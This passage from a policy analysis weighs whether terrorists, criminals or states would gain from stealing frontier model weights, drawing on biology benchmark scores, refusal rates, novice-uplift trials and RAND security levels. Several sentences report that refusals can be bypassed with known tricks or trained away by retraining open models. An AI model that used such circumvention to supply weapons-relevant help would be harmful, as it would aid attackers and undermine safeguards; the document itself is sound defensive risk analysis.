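- Closed models can get a group past a step where free models fail.
- The remaining obstacles are practical ones, such as laboratory skill, that no model yet removes.

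Stealing a closed model helps a terrorist group only if the model can do something essential that free ones can't. That may depend on the group's skills, since a beginner and a trained biologist get stuck on different things. It may also change when a new closed model comes out, and again when free models catch up.

Even if closed models are better in this way, a theft may not save much time. Suppose a weapon project takes two years and free models are six months behind. The group could start with a free model and switch to a better one when it appeared, so a stolen model would bring the attack forward by six months at most. Those months could still matter a great deal to the victims, but the group would have to risk a theft to gain them.

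### Why developers treat their models as a biological risk

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution, as the tests did not establish that the models would provide such help.

Developers have since become more definite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At the higher level, CB-2, it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

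Other companies use different scales. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper about a test of models' refusals, notes that OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as "High" for biological and chemical risk. Google DeepMind places Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, although Gemini 3 Pro reached the early-warning threshold. Because each company defines its own levels, these ratings are a poor guide to which model would help a terrorist most.

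At the lower level, terrorists have little reason to steal a model today. The concern that closed models could help a novice first arose in 2025, and free models have usually caught up with closed ones within about seven months. If the models of 2025 could help a novice, the best free models of late 2026 probably can too.

Anthropic has provided the best evidence that a theft could still be worthwhile. In June 2026, it wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that its case for placing the model below CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. In an earlier Anthropic test, plans by PhD-level biologists using Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for plans by those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable. A thief would gain only the model's advantage over the best free model, which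 is probably smaller than its advantage over the internet alone.

Anthropic may have based these judgements on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on LessWrong. With so few, the company could easily have rated the model's risk too high or too low.

### How open models score on biology

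Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models, including the company's own, on four tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The expert scores used as reference points come from people who, on most of the tests, answered only questions in their own field.

| Subject | Expert reference | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
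| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% (Beam) |

The weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the pathogen test, well above the expert reference. A terrorist who only needs expert answers to written questions can therefore get them from many free models.

High scores don't prove that a model would be useful in practice, because the tests require knowledge, not a finished experiment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that a model's score can be too high if its training data contained material similar to the questions.

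Reflection AI tested no closed models, so its results don't show how much better a stolen closed model would be. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, but a model that far behind can still do much worse on the hardest problems.

OpenAI's 2025 study (Wallace et al.) is a better test of what an attacker could do. The researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, assuming an attacker with expert knowledge of AI and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests.

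OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" level. The researchers did not give rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models. The study is good evidence that the gap in biology was small in August 2025, but because all of the models it tested are more than a year old, it is much weaker evidence about the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

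The study also raises doubts about partial data filtering. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount. Bengio and colleagues found that leaving out dangerous material can greatly slow harmful retraining, and this may still hold for developers who remove nearly all of it.

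### Open models' biological safeguards

CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known tricks for getting past refusals often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

Open models differ widely in how often they refuse dangerous requests. Reflection AI gave 13 models the 398 high-risk requests in the BioTIER test, all of which a model should refuse. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each refused at most 35.9%. A developer can evidently publish a model that refuses most such requests, but a terrorist can pick a different model or, with enough skill, train the refusals away.

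Safeguards don't always stop people who use models through ordinary accounts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. Terrorists would therefore gain little by stealing a model just to avoid refusals.

### From good answers to laboratory work

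In one study, novices who used AI models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks done on a computer as novices who had only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.6 to 6.9 times. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

The benefit was much smaller in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as work with viruses. They assigned 77 to use the leading closed models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off.

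Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. People with AI did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before they failed. Combining the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

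So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Participants also received a working laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention.

The trial used closed models, but its results now apply better to free ones. The newest OpenAI model its participants could use was GPT-5, and Kimi K2.6, a free model, passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index in April 2026. A novice with a free model can therefore probably get at least as much help today as the participants did. Today's closed models might help more, and a result from 2025 can't rule that out.

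Reflection AI's newer trial of 20 people is too small to settle the matter. Ten people without a science background used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory project, which nobody carried out. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure how much either model added. It does show that most beginners can't write even a passable plan in a few hours with an expert-level model.

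For beginners, practical obstacles still seem to matter more than the choice of model. Terrorist groups with skilled biologists are the most likely to gain from a stolen model, but the published trials provide the least evidence about them. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more from AI because they can spot its mistakes and ask better questions, though their trial included only novices.

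### How far money and scientists carried Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that spent about $69 million on sarin, came closer than any other terrorist group to having the resources of a small state. It recruited science graduates, owned companies and built its own chemical plant. In June 1994 it killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto, and in March 1995 it killed at least 13 on the Tokyo subway and injured thousands. Its leaders had hoped to kill far more. The cult also tried repeatedly to use biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, those attempts killed nobody.

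Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists with degrees, but its biological weapons did not work, which supports the view that practical obstacles matter most. Still, a good model might have helped the group. Its scientists had enough training to ask sensible questions and test the answers, and some of their failures came from mistakes that an experienced adviser might have noticed. Today a free model could give much of that advice.

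Aum might even have been able to steal a model. In late 1994, members got into a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries research centre in Hiroshima with an employee's help and copied technical documents. In 2000, Japanese police found that companies linked to the cult had written software for government agencies and large businesses, including a system for tracking police cars. A similar group might place a follower at an AI company or one of its suppliers. It could also afford to run the model, since 32 suitable chips would cost about $1.3 million, or 2% of what Aum spent on sarin.

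Very few terrorist groups are like Aum, since most have neither the hackers nor the money to steal weights. Under the assumptions used for criminals, a successful theft would cost $4 million on average, as much as eighty plots at $50,000 each. A group would probably expect the eighty plots to do more damage.

Trying to steal weights could also ruin the group's other plans. A break-in at a leading AI company would bring in the FBI and perhaps several intelligence services, just when the group most needs to avoid notice. Downloading Kimi attracts no such attention. Even a group like Aum would do better to start with a free model and steal a closed one only if it got stuck on a problem the closed model could clearly solve. It would have trouble learning in advance whether the closed model could solve it, because that model's safeguards are meant to block such questions.

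### If someone else publishes stolen weights

Terrorists could get a frontier model without stealing it if a state, an employee or an activist took the weights and put them online. The thief would bear the cost and risk, and any group could then download the weights.

A state that stole model weights would rarely want to publish them. Its advantage comes from having a model that its own enemies and its rivals' enemies lack, and publishing the weights would end that advantage at once. The developer could compare the published file with its own, confirm the theft and start looking for how the thieves got in. The state would also be arming groups that might attack it. In 2024, Islamic State's Afghan branch carried out mass killings in both Iran and Russia, two of the states with the most reason to steal American weights.

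A state might still publish a stolen model to hurt the company that made it, or leak one by accident. If it published deliberately, it would lose least by waiting until free models had almost caught up, but by then the weights would add little to what terrorists already had. If it wanted to help one armed group, it could run the model itself and pass on the answers, which would let it decide what the group learned and keep the weights secret.

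An employee or activist who wants all models to be open is more likely to publish stolen weights, because publication is the purpose of the theft. The American soldier Chelsea Manning did something similar in 2010, when she gave hundreds of thousands of secret government documents to WikiLeaks without asking for money. An employee who leaked a model might not intend to help terrorists, and might believe that researchers and defenders would benefit more.

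Publication of the stolen weights would be irreversible, and anyone using them would be free of the developer's filters. Someone with the necessary skill would probably soon train away the remaining refusals and share that version too, so a terrorist group would not need its own AI expert.

Small groups would still struggle to run the model. Reputable hosting companies compete to offer Kimi and GLM but would probably refuse to offer stolen weights, so a group would have to rent its own chips or find a less careful host. Others might distil the leaked model into smaller ones that run on cheap computers, but these would lose some of its ability on hard problems, which is the main reason a terrorist would want the stolen model.

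The harm from a leak depends on how much sooner it gives terrorists an ability that free models would have given them anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that public access to a model adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. If the model leaks six months before a free model of equal ability is released, the leak adds 500 expected deaths. This could justify heavy spending on security, even though no terrorist group would find the theft worth attempting. But after its release, the free model would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, which guarding the closed model's weights would not prevent.

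A single leaked model could remain the best source of dangerous biological advice for a long time if the developers of open models keep dangerous biology out of their training data. Closed companies have good reasons to teach their models biology, since medical researchers want to use them. Free models might then match the leaked model at programming and mathematics within months but stay behind it in biology for years. The more carefully open developers filtered their data, the longer that gap would last.

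## Deciding which thieves to defend against, and when to reassess

Protecting a model's weights from a leading state costs a developer far more than protecting them from criminals, and it slows the developer's staff more. How much protection makes sense depends on which thieves would gain enough to try. That can change within months, because closed models sometimes pull far ahead of open ones, and the developers of open models may stop publishing their weights.

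### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades protection in five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to withstand attacks from the operational capacity (OC) category with the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3 attacks.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor logins, a record of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
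| SL3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard, approval of sensitive access by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

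RAND is less confident about the top level. It says an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best effort. The measures that most restrict staff were the most controversial. Some experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

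Limits on outgoing data are particularly useful when the lag is short. If a server's hardware caps outgoing data at 100 kilobytes a second, enough for about 25,000 tokens of text, a file the size of Kimi K3's (1.56 terabytes) would take 180 days to copy out. Free models might have caught up by then. But a thief who copied different parts of the file from ten servers at once would need only 18 days, so the company would also have to limit the total across servers. RAND's experts argued over whether such limits work and how much they would hamper legitimate use.

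### Which attackers the developers plan for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving a set of protections it calls ASL-3. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic hopes these will keep its models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but it won't promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. "Most attackers" could easily leave out the few states with the most to gain. In May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard also didn't cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by any insider working for a state.

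Anthropic recommends protection roughly equal to SL4, but only as an industry-wide standard for models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that dramatically speed up AI research. It says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.

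This argument has some force for theft, since a state that can't get into Anthropic might steal a similar model from a less careful company. But when one company is well ahead, as Anthropic probably was with Mythos Preview, a thief can't get an equal model from a less secure rival. The leading company therefore has good reason to strengthen its protection even if nobody else does.

Anthropic's schedule is also tight. It thinks its models could dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, but it aims to broadly strengthen its internal security by 1 July 2027. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done less work on the physical security these would need.

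OpenAI says less publicly about which attackers it is trying to stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-person approval, access rate limits and staff screening. It discusses insiders but doesn't specify whether the controls should withstand criminals, ordinary state operations or a leading state's best effort. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, because its models are approaching or reaching the document's most serious thresholds.

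Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. These recommendations don't show what protection the company has achieved.

### Whether to stop criminals if states can still get in

A sceptic might say SL3, roughly the level security reviews found at Anthropic and OpenAI, protects little of value. Most criminals and terrorists gain little from stolen weights, and the states that gain most can get past it. On this view, a developer should either pay for much stronger security or spend the money on something else, such as helping the public fix software flaws before attackers find them.

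The invented example supports the first half of that conclusion. The state's $600 million gain from a six-month lead justifies a $10 million OC4 operation but not a $1 billion OC5 one. SL3 might not stop the cheaper operation, while SL4 would require the more expensive one. Moving from SL3 to SL4 could therefore deter the state, and going further to SL5 would add little as long as the lead stayed at six months.

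That result depends on the state paying close to the maximum. If it could reuse tools and run the operation for $300 million, it would break even with a 50% chance of success. SL4 is therefore a strong deterrent in the example, but not a guarantee.

SL3 still matters because weaker thieves can sell or publish what they steal. Insiders are the clearest example, since they need almost no budget. RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2, but its SL2 measures are not designed to stop them. A developer that settled for SL2 because criminals gain little from running a stolen model would be vulnerable to an employee who has a buyer or wants all models to be public.

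Basic protection is also fairly cheap. RAND says companies get many safeguards just by using modern software and cloud providers, and many already have most of the lower-level measures. Costs rise steeply at the higher levels, but each level includes everything below it, so money spent on SL3 also pays for part of SL4.

The strongest protection should go first to unreleased models, which are worth the most to a thief. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. An unreleased model is also easier to isolate in one respect, because customers don't need online access to it at all hours. But the company's researchers may use it constantly, and strict isolation would slow them down.

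Using SL3 for every closed model that is still ahead of the free ones, and SL4 for the most capable unreleased models, therefore seems better than either of the sceptic's alternatives. A company that can't yet reach SL4 could still reduce its risk by keeping fewer copies of its newest model and letting fewer people use it before release.

Companies may need government help to go further. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible ways to improve AI security by importance. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, hardware that protects weights even while a model is running came fourth, and a tamper-proof device for storing weights came eighth. The paper also calls for public money for protections that a company can't justify commercially. It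 discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations.

Deterrence threatens thieves with losses if they are caught, rather than making it more expensive to break in. If the state in the example had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a threatened loss of $6 billion would cancel its $600 million gain. Sanctions or lost access to chips might do that much damage to a large economy. But the threat works only if the state believes investigators could identify it as the thief, so companies also need to detect thefts and share evidence with the government.

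### Tying protection to the best free model

RAND points out that once a model's weights are public, securing particular copies no longer has any value. A closed model that free models have overtaken needs less protection for similar reasons. Its developer might still guard it because a rival's army uses it, or because the weights reveal unpublished training methods, but it could reasonably move its best security staff to a newer model.

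The US government once based an export control on this comparison. In January 2025, the Commerce Department created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The control exempted models with published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was rescinding the wider rule containing this control and would not enforce it.

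The control would have covered lawful transfers and could not have stopped a thief, but its exemption was a sensible way to avoid guarding capabilities that anyone can download. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt. However, overall power is too crude a measure, because a closed model could trail the best open model in general ability and still be far better at hacking or biology.

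OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly allows the company to relax its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company. If the rival has published its weights, the last condition is easy to meet, because those weights have no protection from theft. The first condition is harder to meet, because a free model might cross the same danger threshold as OpenAI's model but succeed much less often, and a thief would then still gain from stealing the better one.

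### Changes that call for a new assessment

OpenAI plans to review both of its frameworks at least once a year. That is too slow for deciding which thieves to defend against when free models are only about six months behind closed ones. Within a year, free models could catch up with today's closed models, and a new closed model could be ahead again. Companies should also reassess after particular events.

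The clearest of these is a jump in closed models' abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only "High", the level below critical. A company should reassess when early tests suggest such a jump, before its staff begin using the model widely. The jump gives all thieves who want the new ability more reason to steal the weights, and China may have the most reason.

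A second reason to reassess is a decision to hold closed models back. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Theft may be the only way to get the abilities of a model that the public can't use, and the longer the pause lasts, the more a thief gains from an early copy.

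Keeping a finished model private makes theft more attractive, but delaying the training of new models may make it less so. In the same announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. If open developers keep working at their usual pace during such delays, they get closer to the frontier and the gain from theft shrinks.

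Open developers might also publish later or stop publishing. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access. It acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model once it was released, according to Axios. In the invented example, two more weeks of lag raise the advantage from 30 point-months to about 35. The criminals gain another $52,000, not enough to change their decision. A permanent delay of a year would matter far more, and so would a decision by Alibaba to stop publishing its best models. Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases in April.

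Governments could make that decision for the developers. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but exempted anything already public through open-source releases or papers. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. If the final rules keep these provisions and officials grant licences quickly, thieves outside China will still have good free models. Slow or refused licences would be a reason to reassess, as would American restrictions, which could make new open models harder to obtain or host. According to Axios, the Trump administration appeared to be considering such restrictions in August.

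Free models can also improve faster than expected, which reduces the gain from theft. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further, which more than doubled the model's score at building attacks on Chrome, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer therefore can't assume that its lead will last until a rival trains an entirely new model. It should compare its models with each major open release, and may find that an older model no longer needs the strongest protection.

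Finally, attackers can become more capable. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Its cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the more capable Fable or Mythos models. "Collapsed" is probably too strong for the theft of frontier weights, because AI can't replace all of a state's advantages. But if small groups can now mount attacks that once needed a large team, a company that met SL3 against the attackers of 2024 may not meet it today.

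### What an 18-month lag would change

Suppose that free models were 18 months behind instead of six, with everything else in the example unchanged. They still gain ten points every six months, so the stolen model starts 30 points ahead. The advantage is nine times as large because the lead starts three times as large and lasts three times as long.

| | Six-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|
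| Lead when stolen | 10 points | 30 points |
| Total advantage | 30 point-months | 270 point-months |
| Value to the criminals | $300,000 | $2.7 million |
| Value to the state | $600 million | $5.4 billion |

The biggest change is in how much effort the state would put in. A $10 million attempt was already worthwhile, but a $1 billion operation now pays if it has better than about a one-in-five chance of success. SL4 would no longer be a strong deterrent, and the developer would have good reason to aim for SL5.

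The criminals' decision changes only if they can steal cheaply or reliably. With an 18-month lag, renting chips would cost them about $830,000 and leave nearly $1.9 million. An attempt that costs $1 million would then need a better than 50% chance of success to be profitable. If AI cut the cost of the attempt to $100,000, even a one-in-four chance would be enough. With a six-month lag, renting chips would take nearly all of the $300,000 they stood to gain, so the same $100,000 attempt would lose money. A longer lag and cheaper hacking could therefore together turn ordinary gangs into likely thieves, though neither would alone.

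The cause of a longer lag also affects who gains from it. If an American company makes a sudden advance, the lag grows for every thief, including the Chinese state. If Chinese companies stop publishing their weights, it grows for Russia, Iran and criminals but not for the Chinese state.

In that second case, the gap might not close steadily. If free models stopped improving, a stolen model only ten points better would keep its whole lead. Over 18 months, that would add up to 180 point-months, six times the original advantage. A state that had no reason to steal a model in 2026 might then have a strong reason to, even if American models had not improved any faster.

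A developer can restrict access to a model within days, but RAND says some SL5 measures may take years to build. A developer that waits to start on those measures until freely downloadable models are 18 months behind the frontier will probably finish too late. It should base quick measures, such as limits on how many staff have access, on the current lag. It should plan isolated data centres and special hardware for the longest lag that seems reasonably likely by the time they are ready.
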